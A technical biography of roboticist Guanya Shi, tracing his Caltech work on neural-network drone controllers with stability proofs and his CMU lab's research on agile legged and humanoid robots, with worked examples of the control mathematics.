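# Guanya Shi: a professional biography, from learning and control at Caltech to the CMU Robotics Institute

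## Who is Guanya Shi, and how did he come to Carnegie Mellon?

Guanya Shi (石冠亚) is a roboticist who combines machine learning with control theory, the mathematics of making machines move as intended. He is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute in Pittsburgh, where he leads the LeCAR Lab (Learning and Control for Agile Robotics). According to his homepage, he is also an Amazon Scholar in the company's Frontier AI & Robotics team. As a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), he became known for drone flight controllers that run neural networks on board but still have mathematical guarantees. At Carnegie Mellon (CMU), he and his students have shifted mostly to humanoid robots.

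On his CMU faculty page, Shi states three goals: to bring learning and control into one framework, to design algorithms with formal guarantees of safety, stability and robustness, and to enable new kinds of agile movement in robots. Safety here means physical safety, such as keeping a drone from hitting the ground or a humanoid from falling on someone.

### Two ways to balance a broomstick

Anyone who has balanced a broomstick upright on an open palm has solved a small control problem. Gravity tips the stick, and the hand has to slide under it before it falls. A control engineer begins with the stick's *dynamics*, the equations that say how its motion changes with the forces on it. For a light, stiff stick with a weight at height *l* above the hand, leaning by a small angle θ, they come down to one line:

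l θ″ = g θ − a

Here θ″ is the rate at which the fall speeds up, g is the pull of gravity, and a is the sideways acceleration of the hand toward the side where the stick leans. If the hand stays still, a is zero and any lean makes itself worse. The engineer therefore adds a *controller*, the rule that turns the measured state and the goal into motor commands, many times a second. A good one here is a = k₁θ + k₂θ′, where θ′ is the speed of the fall and k₁ and k₂ are two numbers the engineer picks. In words: accelerate the hand toward the lean, harder if the stick leans further or falls faster. Substituting this into the first line gives

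l θ″ = −(k₁ − g) θ − k₂ θ′

With k₁ larger than g and k₂ above zero, this is the equation of a spring with friction, so the stick returns to upright from any small lean. The engineer knows this before trying it with a real broom. If a steady draft pushes on the stick with an extra acceleration d, the stick settles at a lean of d/(k₁ − g). An engineer would call this a *stability guarantee*, a proof that under stated assumptions the error shrinks to a bounded size and stays within that bound. The proof depends heavily on those assumptions, and it no longer applies if the stick bends or the hand lags behind its commands.

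A machine-learning researcher approaches the broom with data instead of equations. The controller is now a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers, and a controller in this form is called a *policy*. To set the numbers, the researcher can use *reinforcement learning*, in which the policy tries something and receives a score (the *reward*, say one point for each second the broom stays up), and an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to favor whatever scored well. An untrained policy drops the broom thousands of times, so most of this practice takes place in *simulation*, a computer program that steps the dynamics forward in time and in which a fall does no damage.

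Policies of this kind can cope with effects that nobody knows how to describe with simple equations, such as the turbulent air under a drone, but they usually lack such a proof. Learning theorists typically prove theorems about the average error on data that resemble the training data, and a moving robot doesn't encounter only such data. One slightly wrong command takes it to a state a little unlike anything in training, the next command is worse, and the errors compound.

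Shi opens his doctoral thesis, *Reliable Learning and Control in Dynamic Environments* (2023), with his case for joining the two traditions. He argues that deep learning had so far succeeded where mistakes do little harm, such as an odd move in the board game Go or a robot hand dropping a Rubik's cube. He contrasts these with aircraft, recalling an aerospace director who visited Caltech and was keen to use deep learning in aircraft design and operation but added, "I need some guarantees." He also cites fatality rates from a talk by the Caltech control theorist Richard Murray. For every billion miles traveled in the United States, human-driven cars kill about 7 people, buses and trains 0.1 to 0.4, and airplanes 0.07. Murray's table had a question mark for self-driving cars, because in 2022 they had not yet covered enough miles for a reliable figure.

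The airplane figure works out to one death in roughly 14 billion miles, a rate far too low to confirm with test flights of a new controller. That is a good reason to want proofs, but it gives less support to the idea that proofs would be enough, because the figure reflects the work of pilots, mechanics and inspectors as well as the mathematics of the autopilot. In his thesis, Shi asks the more modest question of how to keep the advantages of deep learning while matching the safety of human operators or classical methods.

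### Tsinghua and Caltech

Shi earned a bachelor's degree (B.E.) in mechanical engineering from Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2017. He graduated summa cum laude, according to a University of Chicago profile from his time as a doctoral student. A speaker's biography in the University of Illinois' *Siebel School Speaker Series Master Calendar* also lists a dual degree in economics. His PhD, from Caltech, is in Control and Dynamical Systems. Some biographies from his student years give his field as Computing and Mathematical Sciences, the name of the Caltech department that teaches the subject.

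Shi's two advisers were Soon-Jo Chung, who works on the control of aerospace vehicles, and Yisong Yue, who works on machine learning. Chung's field supplied the drones, the nonlinear equations of flight and the expectation that a controller comes with a stability proof. Machine learning added networks fitted to flight data and a theory of how large their errors can be on new data. Shi's thesis combines the two fields by using learning theory to bound the network's prediction error, then using that bound in a control-theory calculation of how far the drone can stray from its path. In the broomstick example, the network predicts the draft and the controller cancels the predicted part. The first bound limits the draft that remains, and the second limits how far that draft can make the broomstick lean.

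The thesis draws on fourteen papers, and both advisers are co-authors on ten of them. Shi writes that he led six of the projects and co-led a seventh, on flight in strong wind, with Michael O'Connell of Chung's lab. He designed three others and mentored their first authors, the undergraduates Chenkai Yu and Weici Pan. He contributed algorithms or proofs to the remaining four. He lists among his funders the military research agency DARPA, the arms maker Raytheon, the National Science Foundation, and Caltech's Center for Autonomous Systems and Technologies.

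Adam Wierman, a Caltech professor who studies algorithms that must make decisions before all their input is available, co-wrote six of the fourteen papers, all of them theoretical. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning professor at Caltech, co-wrote five, the earliest a 2019 paper on landing drones. Guannan Qu, a postdoctoral researcher in the same circle, co-wrote two. He later joined CMU, where he and Shi jointly advised two of the LeCAR Lab's first doctoral students, according to the lab.

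Shi's longest-running collaboration outside Caltech began at the chip maker NVIDIA, where he was a research intern in 2020. His mentors there were Yuke Zhu, Stan Birchfield, Fabio Ramos and Jonathan Tremblay. With them he wrote a paper for ICRA 2021, a large robotics conference, about robots that locate objects by camera. Before an arm can grasp a carton of milk, a network has to estimate the carton's position and orientation, and engineers want to know how far to trust that estimate. Shi and his co-authors ran several separately trained networks on the same image and used the disagreement between them to measure uncertainty. Shi led the project, designed the algorithm and helped run the tests on a real robot arm. The paper shares the main concern of his flight papers, that a learned component may be wrong without warning, although it involves no drones and no stability proof. Zhu still collaborates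 with Shi and has co-authored papers with him on humanoid robots in 2025 and 2026.

Shi defended the thesis on 21 July 2022. Joel Burdick, a Caltech roboticist, chaired the committee, and the other members were Wierman, Chung and Yue. Shi deposited the thesis in Caltech's library on 9 August 2022, but it is dated 2023, probably because Caltech holds its commencement in June and a candidate who defends in July belongs to the following year's class. Shi and CMU both date the PhD to 2022.

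### Washington and Pittsburgh

Shi had been presenting the work at other universities for months before his defense. He spoke at Duke on 10 February 2022. The abstract in Duke University's *Safety-Critical Learning and Control in Dynamic Environments* (2022) begins with the same words as the thesis abstract, and the thesis title only changes "Safety-Critical" to "Reliable". The date fits the season when American universities interview new professors, and in the thesis Shi thanks Murray, Steve Brunton and Katie Bouman for their help while he was on the academic job market.

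The search ended at CMU, but he first went to Seattle as a postdoctoral scholar at the University of Washington, where he worked on learning and control for drones and other robots. He already knew Byron Boots, a roboticist at Washington, whom he thanks in his thesis as one of his collaborators outside Caltech. He secured the CMU post while he was still at Washington. The University of Chicago's list of former workshop participants, *2021 Rising Stars*, gives his current position as postdoctoral scholar at Washington and his upcoming one as assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon. According to his homepage, he started at CMU in September 2023, about fourteen months after his thesis defense.

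Shi continued his thesis research program at Carnegie Mellon. The LeCAR Lab's first website repeated, almost word for word, the thesis abstract's argument that in safety-critical settings a learning system has to interact with the rest of the machine in a way that guards against catastrophic failure. It also repeated the argument that such a system should build on prior knowledge so that it needs less data. The range of machines has since changed. Shi's student biographies mention machine learning, control theory and "autonomy", while his current homepage mentions general-purpose robots and gives humanoids as the example.

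### Honors and editorial work

Shi's four main personal honors all date from his years as a doctoral student. Two of them come from Caltech. The Simoudis Discovery Prize, which he held for 2020–21, provides seed money for new projects where big data, machine learning and autonomy meet, according to Caltech's *Prize Fellowships*. A faculty committee chooses among proposals from students and postdocs. Qu had won it the year before. The Ben P.C. Chou Doctoral Prize, which Shi received in 2022, goes to an outstanding dissertation in information science and technology. Caltech has named one winner a year since 2017.

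The University of Chicago chose him for the autumn 2021 cohort of Rising Stars in Data Science, a workshop where doctoral students and postdocs who are about to move to their next post present their research. The university says the workshop aims to celebrate and speed up their careers. Shi's talk had the same title as the one he gave at Duke three months later.

The fourth honor is the Yunfan Award of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), a yearly event in Shanghai. The organizers created it in 2020 to recognize people early in their AI careers. The first round had 20 recipients, all under 35, according to the Chinese University of Hong Kong's notice *Prof. Bolei Zhou Won the WAIC Yunfan Award*. By 2024 the award had two lists, according to the UM-SJTU Joint Institute in Shanghai: "Bright Stars", for ten established technical people under 35, and "Stars of Tomorrow". Shi must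 have received his award in 2020 or 2021, since his profile for the Chicago workshop of November 2021 already includes it.

He is also an associate editor of *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters*, a journal in which he had published as a student. An associate editor finds reviewers for submitted papers and recommends which to accept. *Building Generalist Robots with Agility via Learning and Control*, the CMU Robotics Institute's announcement of an October 2024 seminar, already includes the post in his biography. He still held it in May 2025, when he gave the talk announced in the institute's *Structured and Adaptive Real2Sim2Real RL for Humanoid Whole-Body Control and Loco-Manipulation*. In place of his Caltech prizes, his biography by then listed two paper awards for which he and his co-authors were finalists, at the robotics conferences RSS in 2024 and ICRA in 2025.

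## What did he work out at Caltech and the University of Washington?

In his thesis, Shi describes three obstacles besides safety to using deep learning in aircraft: flight data are expensive to collect, onboard computing power is limited, and conditions such as wind keep changing. Physics already describes most of a drone's motion well, so he addressed these problems by having the network learn only what the physics leaves out. A conventional controller with a stability proof flies the drone.

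### One equation with an unknown force

Shi writes a robot's dynamics as

M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + g(q) = Bu + f

Here q lists the robot's position coordinates, and each dot stands for a rate of change, so q̇ is velocity and q̈ is acceleration. The inertia matrix M(q) acts as mass. The term C(q, q̇)q̇ covers forces caused by the motion itself, such as the sideways pull on someone walking across a turning carousel, and g(q) is gravity. On the right, u is the list of motor commands, and the matrix B converts them into forces. The term f covers all other forces on the robot, which for a drone come mostly from the air. An engineer can write down or measure every term except f, the *residual dynamics*. A network trained on flight data estimates it as f̂.

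The controller compares the robot's motion with the desired path q_d and computes a combined error, s = (q̇ − q̇_d) + Λ(q − q_d), where Λ is a positive number or matrix that the engineer picks. Driving s to zero also drives the position error to zero. The command comes from

Bu = M(q)q̈_r + C(q, q̇)q̇_r + g(q) − Ks − f̂

where q̇_r = q̇_d − Λ(q − q_d) is the desired velocity, corrected for the position error, and K is another positive gain. The terms before −Ks are the forces that known physics calls for, −Ks pushes back against the error, and −f̂ cancels the predicted force. Putting this command into the equation of motion leaves

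Mṡ + Cs + Ks = f − f̂

Only the network's mistake, f − f̂, still pushes the robot off course. For a drone's position, M is its mass and C is zero. If the mistake never exceeds ε, then s shrinks to at most ε/K and the position error to at most ε/(KΛ). In the example of the broomstick in a draft, ε corresponds to the part of the draft that nobody predicted.

The scheme assumes the motors can push the robot in every direction. A quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, can only push in the direction its rotors point, so Shi splits the task. An outer controller computes the required force about 50 times a second, and a faster inner controller tilts the drone to point the rotors in that direction. The proof relies on the inner controller following these commands quickly enough, and Shi notes that the split may not suit acrobatics such as flips.

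### Neural-Lander

When a drone is close to the floor, the floor blocks the air its rotors push down, which adds lift. Pilots call this the ground effect, and it can leave the drone hovering just above its landing spot. In *Neural Lander* (2018), presented at ICRA in 2019, Shi, Shi and colleagues trained a network to predict this extra lift.

An expert pilot flew the drone by hand for 350 seconds, mostly at heights between 5 cm and 1.5 m, with random movements in the last 100 seconds. The team calculated the air's force on the drone at each moment by subtracting gravity and the expected rotor thrust from the drone's mass times its acceleration. The network learned to predict that force from the drone's height, velocity, orientation and motor commands.

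During training, the team capped the network's *Lipschitz constant*, a bound on how much a function's output can change per unit change in its input. Each layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix and then replaces negative numbers with zero. The replacement never moves two inputs further apart, and the matrix stretches the distance between them by at most its spectral norm. Multiplying the spectral norms of all the layers therefore gives a bound for the whole network. *Spectral normalization* scales the matrices down so that this product stays below a chosen cap γ.

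The controller needs the cap because the air's force depends on the motor speeds, which the controller is trying to compute. The command u therefore appears on both sides of the equation Bu = (known terms) − f̂(u). The drone solves it by repeatedly feeding the previous command into f̂ to get the next one. If γ times the norm of B's inverse is below 1, each round brings the command closer to the solution.

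For example, using invented numbers, suppose a single motor has B = 1, so that u = c − f̂(u). The right command is 2 when f̂(u) = 0.5u and c = 3, and also when f̂(u) = 1.5u and c = 5. Both calculations start from a guess of 1.

| Round | Command (Lipschitz constant 0.5) | Error | Command (Lipschitz constant 1.5) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 2.25 |
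| 3 | 2.125 | 0.125 | 5.375 | 3.375 |
| 4 | 1.9375 | 0.0625 | −3.0625 | 5.0625 |

Each round multiplies the error by the Lipschitz constant. With a constant of 1.5, the commands swing further each round between too much thrust and negative thrust.

The real drone has time for only one round per control cycle, so the stability proof must assume that commands change little between cycles. It also assumes that the desired path has bounded speed and acceleration, and that the network's error stays below some ε everywhere the drone may go. The position error then shrinks exponentially to at most ε/(Λ(K − γρ)), where ρ measures how fast the commands change. (With matrices, the smallest eigenvalues of Λ and K take their place.) Lowering the cap makes this bound smaller, but if the cap is too low, the network cannot follow a force that changes steeply, and ε grows.

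The theorem depends mainly on the assumption about ε. Shi and colleagues support it with evidence that networks predict well on data resembling their training data. That evidence concerns typical errors, but the theorem requires a bound on the largest error. The cap helps somewhat because it limits how sharply the network's output can change between training points, but bounding the error there would also require knowing how steeply the true force changes.

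In ten test flights, the drone rose to one meter and came back down. With the baseline controller, which had no term for the air's force, it finished 13 cm above the floor, while with Neural-Lander it reached the floor. With a network retrained on flights near a table, Neural-Lander reduced the average height error from 15.3 cm to 2.7 cm on an elliptical path partly over the table. The network also predicted the ground effect better than a standard formula from helicopter theory, but the team did not report flying the drone with that formula in the controller. The flights are therefore stronger evidence for compensating for the ground effect than for using a network to do it. Without spectral normalization, the network sometimes produced unexpected commands and the drone crashed, though the team did not report how many times.

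### Neural-Swarm and Neural-Fly

A drone that flies over another blows air down on it. *Neural-Swarm* (2020), by Shi, Wolfgang Hönig, Yue and Chung, predicted this downwash among identical drones and cut the worst height error by at least half. *Neural-Swarm2* (2020), by Shi, Hönig and colleagues, extended the method to drones of two sizes. A small network turns each neighbor's relative position and velocity into a list of numbers, the drone adds up the lists, and another network turns the sum into a predicted force. Because the order of the neighbors doesn't affect the sum and an extra neighbor just adds another list, a model trained on one to three drones can run in a larger group. The training data came from 12 flight scenarios of about 1,000 seconds each.

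When a large drone passed over a small one, the median of the worst height errors fell from 17 cm to 7 cm. In a group of 16, the largest error of one small drone fell only from 15 cm to 10 cm. The force predictions were less accurate in the larger group because a drone could have up to 15 neighbors, and the training flights included at most two.

The 16 drones flew as little as 24 cm apart vertically, and the thesis contrasts this with a safe distance of 60 cm in earlier work. Both figures match the paper, but the network accounts for only part of the difference. Shi and colleagues write that their baseline, the same controller with the predicted force set to zero, was already much more robust than the older controller that needed 60 cm.

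Wind is harder to learn than downwash because it changes during the flight. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, split the unknown force into two factors:

f ≈ φ(q, q̇) a

The network φ captures how the air's force depends on the drone's own motion, and the team trained it once for all winds. The list a holds 12 coefficients that describe the current wind, and the drone adjusts them in flight. A credit-card-sized computer can make this small adjustment 50 times a second, but it could not retrain a whole network that fast.

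The training data were 12 minutes of flight, two minutes in each of six steady winds. Because a drone leans into the wind, φ could learn to identify the wind from the lean, leaving nothing for *a* to describe. To prevent this, the team trained a second network to predict the wind from φ's output and penalized φ whenever the prediction was good. In flight, the controller corrects *a* using both the error in the predicted force and the drone's distance from its path.

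In the thesis summary, Shi gives Neural-Fly's average error as "down to 3cm" in gusty winds of up to 12 m/s and calls this an order of magnitude better than the baselines. The paper reports less dramatic results in comparisons with a conventional nonlinear controller and two methods, INDI and L1 adaptive control, that estimate the disturbing force from recent measurements without a learned model.

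| Wind (m/s) | Conventional (mean error, cm) | INDI | L1 | Neural-Fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| 4.2 | 9.9 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| 8.5 | 14.7 | 8.2 | 11.1 | 5.3 |
| 12.1 | 21.6 | 10.1 | 21.3 | 8.7 |
| 8.5 ± 2.4, varying | 28.2 | 10.3 | 11.6 | 6.9 |

Neural-Fly's error was 3 cm in still air and nearly 9 cm in the strongest wind. The widest gap in the table is about fourfold. O'Connell and colleagues report average improvements of 66% over the conventional controller, 42% over L1 and 35% over INDI. Neural-Fly had the lowest error in every wind, including winds about twice as strong as the 6.1 m/s maximum in its training data. A version whose network was trained on data from a different drone had slightly higher error.

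The stability theorem for Neural-Fly bounds the final position error by a sum of terms for the network's remaining error, the sensor noise, the size of the wind coefficients and how fast they change. Like the proofs for the other two controllers, it does not bound the network's error in air conditions outside its training data. The proofs also assume that the motors deliver the force the controller commands, so they do not cover a motor at its limit or a broken propeller. Most of the test flights were indoors, where cameras around the room tracked the drone. Outdoors with GPS, in a breeze of up to 4.9 m/s, Neural-Fly's average error was 7.5 cm.

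### Safe exploration and the value of foresight

All three controllers learned from flights that a pilot or an existing controller could already make safely. In some settings, such as space exploration, it may be impossible to collect such data in advance. Shi and Anqi Liu, the first author of a 2020 paper on the problem, worked on *safe exploration*, in which the machine gathers its own data without taking risks it cannot measure. It fits a model to the data it has and computes how wrong that model could be in states it has not yet visited. It then plans a path that stays safe even if the model is as wrong as it could be. New data reduce the possible error, so the next path can be less cautious. Shi describes this as the first safe-exploration algorithm with guarantees for learning and control together when new states differ from past data. The team tested it on a simulated pendulum in wind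 and a simulated drone landing.

Other chapters of the thesis apply learning theory to controllers that engineers already trusted. *Model predictive control* (MPC) repeatedly uses a model to plan a short way ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. In *The Power of Predictions in Online Control*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2020) compared MPC with an ideal planner that is given every future disturbance in advance, and called MPC's extra cost over a whole run its dynamic regret. They proved that in a run of T steps, MPC needs predictions only for a number of steps proportional to log T to keep the regret below a fixed limit, however long the run, because the value of each further step of foresight falls exponentially. If, for illustration, each one halves the extra cost per step, ten steps of foresight cut it about a thousandfold, which is enough for a run of 1,000 steps, and twenty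 are enough for a million. They also proved that no other method could achieve this with much less foresight. The theorem requires known linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and exact predictions, so it does not apply directly to a drone in turbulent air. Later work in the thesis allows inexact predictions and systems that change over time.

### Learning to fly at Washington

At the University of Washington, Shi returned to the question of which data a robot should collect, working with Andrew Wagenmaker and Kevin Jamieson. Their paper, *Optimal Exploration for Model-Based RL in Nonlinear Systems* (2023), concerns reinforcement learning (RL) in which the robot first learns a model of its dynamics and then derives a policy from it. In earlier work on linear systems, Wagenmaker and Jamieson had studied how to focus exploration on what matters for the task. For example, a robot balancing a broomstick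 should use its trials to learn the stick's length rather than its air resistance, because errors in the length degrade the controller's performance far more.

The other project from this period moved further from the Caltech approach. In *DATT*, Huang, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) trained a policy to fly a 40-gram quadrotor along paths that no drone can follow exactly, such as a five-pointed star. Boots and Shi were co-authors, and Shi already gave CMU as his affiliation. Conventional controllers need a smooth path because they use its velocity, acceleration and higher derivatives, which don't exist at a sharp corner. The DATT policy instead receives the desired positions for the next 0.6 seconds and learns by trial and error how best to cut the corner. Training took 20 million steps in simulation, a little over three hours on one graphics card.

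DATT trained a neural network policy in simulation, where a random force pushed the drone and the policy received the exact value of that force as an input. This value isn't available on a real drone, so the team estimated it in flight with L1 adaptive control, which they found more robust than a learned estimator. Neural-Lander instead uses a network to estimate the force and a hand-written controller to give the commands.

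On smooth paths, DATT's errors were 34% to 36% smaller than those of the adaptive baselines. On paths with sharp corners, the conventional nonlinear controller failed completely, and DATT's error was 54% smaller than MPC's, with a quarter of the computing time. The team also hung a cardboard plate from the drone and flew it in unsteady wind, and the drone crashed unless the force estimate was on. L1 adaptive control has a proof that its estimate converges, but the proof does not cover the policy that acts on the estimate. Huang and colleagues relied on flight tests to evaluate the policy.

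## What has his lab at Carnegie Mellon built, and how does it handle safety?

The LeCAR Lab launched its website on 17 August 2023, a few weeks before Shi's position began. Its research page listed five themes: guarantees, which Shi had argued for in his thesis; controllers that adapt in real time; reinforcement learning with built-in knowledge of the machine; a common theory for ideas developed separately in learning and control; and groups of robots.

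Shi co-advised each of his first seven students with another professor. Changliu Liu, who studies robot safety, co-advised Tairan He, a doctoral student in robotics. Guannan Qu co-advised Chaoyi Pan and Zeji Yi, doctoral students in electrical and computer engineering. Sebastian Scherer, who later co-wrote the lab's papers on drones that draw and grasp, co-advised the doctoral student Xiaofeng Guo and the master's student Guanqi He. John Dolan co-advised the master's students Wenli Xiao and Yogita Choudhary. Shi taught CMU's Introduction to Robot Learning (16-831) in spring 2024.

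The 2026 papers on the LeCAR Lab's publication page give some idea of who is active now, although a co-author may not be a lab member. Tairan He, Pan and Xiao still lead papers. Newer lead authors include Yuanhang Zhang, Haotian Lin and Harsh Gupta.

### Agile But Safe

*Agile But Safe* (2024) describes a four-legged robot that ran past obstacles at up to 3.1 m/s. Earlier legged robots that avoided collisions had mostly stayed below 1 m/s. The robot, a Unitree Go1 weighing about 12 kg, carried its own camera and computer. The paper's first authors were Tairan He and Chong Zhang, a visiting master's student from ETH Zurich. It was a finalist for the Outstanding Student Paper Award at RSS 2024.

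The team trained the system's four networks in simulation. The *agile policy* does most of the running. It takes inputs including the joint angles, the direction of gravity, the position of the goal and the distances to nearby obstacles, and outputs a target angle for each of the 12 joints. Its reward increases for reaching the goal and running fast, and drops by 100 points for a collision. Many earlier systems used a planner to choose a speed and a separate controller to carry it out. Shi and his colleagues argue that such a planner has to be cautious because it has no information about how well the controller will follow its commands.

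The agile policy still collides, so another network estimates when it is about to. This network approximates a *reach-avoid value*, V, which is zero or below if the agile policy will reach the goal without a collision from the current state s, and positive if it won't. The exact value satisfies

V(s) = max{ζ(s), min{ℓ(s), V(s′)}}

Here s′ is the state one time step later. The function ℓ is zero or below when the robot is at the goal and positive elsewhere, while ζ is positive during a collision and negative otherwise. In an invented example, a run has three steps with ℓ = 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2, so the robot reaches the goal at the third. Without a collision, ζ is −1 throughout, and working backward from the end gives V = −0.2 at every step. If the robot hits a chair at the second step, ζ is 1 there, so V is 1 at that step and 0.6 at the first, where the positive value serves as a warning before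 the collision.

Nobody can calculate V for every state of a running robot, so the team recorded 200,000 simulated runs of the agile policy and trained the network to fit the equation as closely as possible from each step to the next. The network's inputs are the robot's velocity, the goal position and the obstacle distances, but not the joint angles.

When the estimate rises to −0.05 or above, the *recovery policy* takes over. In at most five rounds of adjustment, the robot searches for velocities that would bring the estimate back below −0.05 and picks the one that leads closest to the goal. The recovery policy has learned to reach a commanded velocity as quickly as possible, and the robot may brake by putting its knees on the ground. The agile policy resumes once the estimate is low enough.

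The fourth network converts each depth image from the camera into obstacle distances along 11 rays that fan out across 90 degrees in front of the robot. These distances take much less computation to simulate than images, and a person can check them at a glance.

The team compared the full system with the agile policy alone and with PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method that enforces a safety limit by adjusting the penalty for collisions during training. Each run had eight obstacles in an area of 5.5 by 4 meters, which was more crowded than most of the training courses. The figures average three separately trained versions of each system, with 10,000 test runs.

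| System | Reached goal (%) | Collided (%) | Ran out of time (%) | Average speed when successful (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agile But Safe | 79.1 | 5.7 | 15.2 | 2.08 |
| Agile policy alone | 77.3 | 21.7 | 1.0 | 2.39 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 77.4 | 9.1 | 13.5 | 1.41 |

The safeguard removed about three quarters of the collisions and reduced speed by 13%. It hardly changed how often the robot reached the goal, because most of the avoided collisions became timeouts. Shi and his colleagues explain that the robot can get stuck where dense obstacles form a dead end. When the reward for speed was halved, the full system collided in 2.9% of runs and reached the goal in 85.8%.

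The team ran ten trials on the real robot at each of three sites: a dim corridor, a furnished hall and a playground. The full system reached the goal in at least nine of the ten trials at every site. It also ran on icy snow and carried a 12 kg load.

### What the safeguard guarantees

Agile But Safe, like the flight controllers in Shi's thesis, comes with a theorem, which He and colleagues adapt from earlier work. It guarantees that the agile policy will reach the goal without a collision when V is zero or below, provided that V is exact and the robot follows the simulated dynamics exactly. But the robot acts on a network's estimate of V, and no theorem bounds the error of that estimate. Neural-Lander's stability proof also had to assume a bound on its network's error, but under that assumption it limited how far the drone could stray.

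Even if the error of V were bounded, the recovery policy would not be proven safe. V describes what happens if the agile policy stays in control, so a high value predicts a failure but does not establish that it can be prevented. The search is for a velocity that would be safe if the robot already had it, and He and colleagues assume that the recovery policy gets close enough to that velocity. The robot keeps moving while it changes velocity, and at 3 m/s it covers 30 cm in a tenth of a second.

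The paper describes several cases where the estimate was or could be wrong. In the dim corridor, the ray network missed some objects, which caused the full system's only collision there. The team trained the value network with stationary obstacles, so a person or vehicle moving too fast for the recovery policy to dodge may still hit the robot. At first, the collision function used for the training labels jumped from −1 to 1 at impact, and the network failed to predict collisions with the sides of obstacles. He and his colleagues then made the labels rise gradually over the last ten time steps, which cut the collision rate from 14.7% to 5.7%.

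They chose the threshold of −0.05 to leave room for such errors. The collision rate stayed between 4.3% and 5.8% for thresholds from −0.001 to −0.1. This makes the system easy to tune, but it may also mean that the remaining collisions come from errors much larger than the margin, or from recoveries that fail.

The evidence for safety is therefore a measured collision rate, and it includes few real-world runs. Even ten runs without a collision are statistically compatible with a true collision rate of about one in four. In *From Sim2Real 1.0 to 4.0*, a 2025 talk on humanoids, Shi presents the system as reinforcement learning followed by a "safety filter". That describes its structure well, but the filter does not have the kind of proof that his flight controllers had.

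### Humanoids that copy people

Shi's group turned to humanoids in early 2024, aiming for *whole-body control*, in which one policy moves all the joints together and has to keep the robot balanced while its arms do a task. *Learning Human-to-Humanoid Real-Time Whole-Body Teleoperation* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes H2O, a system they built that lets a person steer a full-size Unitree H1 humanoid by moving in front of a webcam. They presented it as a talk at IROS 2024, a large robotics conference.

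The policy learned from AMASS, a collection of 40 hours of recorded human movement. A robot's limbs have different proportions from a person's, so copying joint angles would put its hands and feet in the wrong places. The team first changed the proportions of a digital human body to resemble the robot's, then posed the robot so that 12 of its joints lined up with the human ones. This conversion, called *retargeting*, produced about 10,000 motion sequences, including some the H1 could not perform, such as cartwheels.

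To find the impossible motions, He and colleagues trained a policy to imitate all the sequences in simulation. They made the task easier by giving the policy the exact position and velocity of each body part and keeping the simulator's physics constant. They discarded the sequences it failed to follow, which left about 8,500. A failure under these conditions suggests that the robot can't perform the motion, although it could also reflect a weakness of that particular policy.

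The policy for the real robot had fewer measurements available. It also had to work despite the *sim2real gap*, the mismatch between the simulator and reality. The team therefore used *domain randomization*, which varies the simulator's physics during training so that one policy works under many conditions. They varied the friction of the ground, changed the mass of each body part by up to 30%, delayed the motor commands by 20 to 60 milliseconds and pushed the robot every five seconds. In simulation, the resulting policy followed 72.5% of the unfiltered motions, compared with 67.9% for one trained without the filtering. The real robot walked, boxed, kicked a ball and pushed a stroller, but it needed motion-capture cameras around the room to measure its speed.

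*OmniH2O* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2024), presented at the Conference on Robot Learning, removed the need for those cameras to measure speed. The policy with full information became a *teacher*. The *student* policy received only what the real robot could measure, over the last 25 time steps, along with target positions for the head and two hands from a virtual-reality headset. The student controlled the simulated robot, and at each state the training program calculated what the teacher would have done and adjusted the student toward that action. Because the student was in control, it also learned what to do in the states that its own mistakes led to.

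The student followed 94.1% of the motions in simulation, almost as many as the teacher's 94.8%. When the team trained the same network by reinforcement learning without a teacher, it followed only 47.1%. Without the 25 steps of history, the student did about as well in simulation, at 93.8%, but its average position error on the real robot rose from 48 to 83 mm, so the simulated scores alone would have given little reason to include the history.

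People could also control the same policy with text instructions, and the language model GPT-4o could choose the robot's movements from camera images. The robot stayed upright when people punched and kicked it. But OmniH2O has no equivalent of the recovery policy in Agile But Safe. Shi and his colleagues acknowledge that the system has no guarantees or safety checks for extreme disturbances or for commands unlike the training data, such as a sudden jump in the target position.

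A separate CMU project, on which Shi is not an author, addresses emergency stops for humanoid robots, which would collapse if their power were cut. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan et al., 2026), from the lab of Shi's frequent co-author Changliu Liu and partners at Siemens, describes a network trained to predict whether the robot could move to a stable stance without falling or hitting anything. In tests on a real robot, the network recognized 94% of the states that simulation had labeled unsafe for stopping, but it raised false alarms in 30% of the safe ones. *Knowing Their Limits*, a September 2026 article from the CMU Robotics Institute, presents it as a monitor for human operators.

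### ASAP

Domain randomization tends to make a policy cautious, because it must work with both weak and strong motors, and this rules out jumps and other fast movements. At Caltech, Shi would have measured the missing forces and trained a network to predict them. In his 2025 talk, he gives three reasons why this may not suit humanoids. The network would need a lot of real-world data, it would need heavy constraints to keep the combined physics plausible, and reinforcement learning would exploit its mistakes.

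Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, corrected the motor commands in the simulator instead. They presented the method at RSS 2025. It has five steps:

1. Train a policy in simulation to copy a human movement from a video.
2. Run the policy on the real robot and record the commands and the resulting motion.
3. Replay the recorded commands in the simulator, where the motion comes out differently. Train a second network to adjust each command until the simulated motion matches the recording.
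4. Leave that network in the simulator, fixed, and continue training the policy there.
5. Run the improved policy on the real robot without the second network.

Shi's example is a real motor that is 80% as strong as the simulated one. Suppose the policy sends a command of 10. The real motor then has the effect of a simulated motor with a command of 8. To reproduce the recording, the second network has to subtract 20% of every command, so its correction is Δa = −0.2a. In the corrected simulator, a policy that needs an effect of 10 learns to send 12.5, because 0.8 × 12.5 = 10. The same command works on the real robot. If the second network stayed switched on there, it would weaken the motor a second time and the effect would be only 8. (The actual commands are target joint angles, so a weak motor affects them less directly than in this example.)

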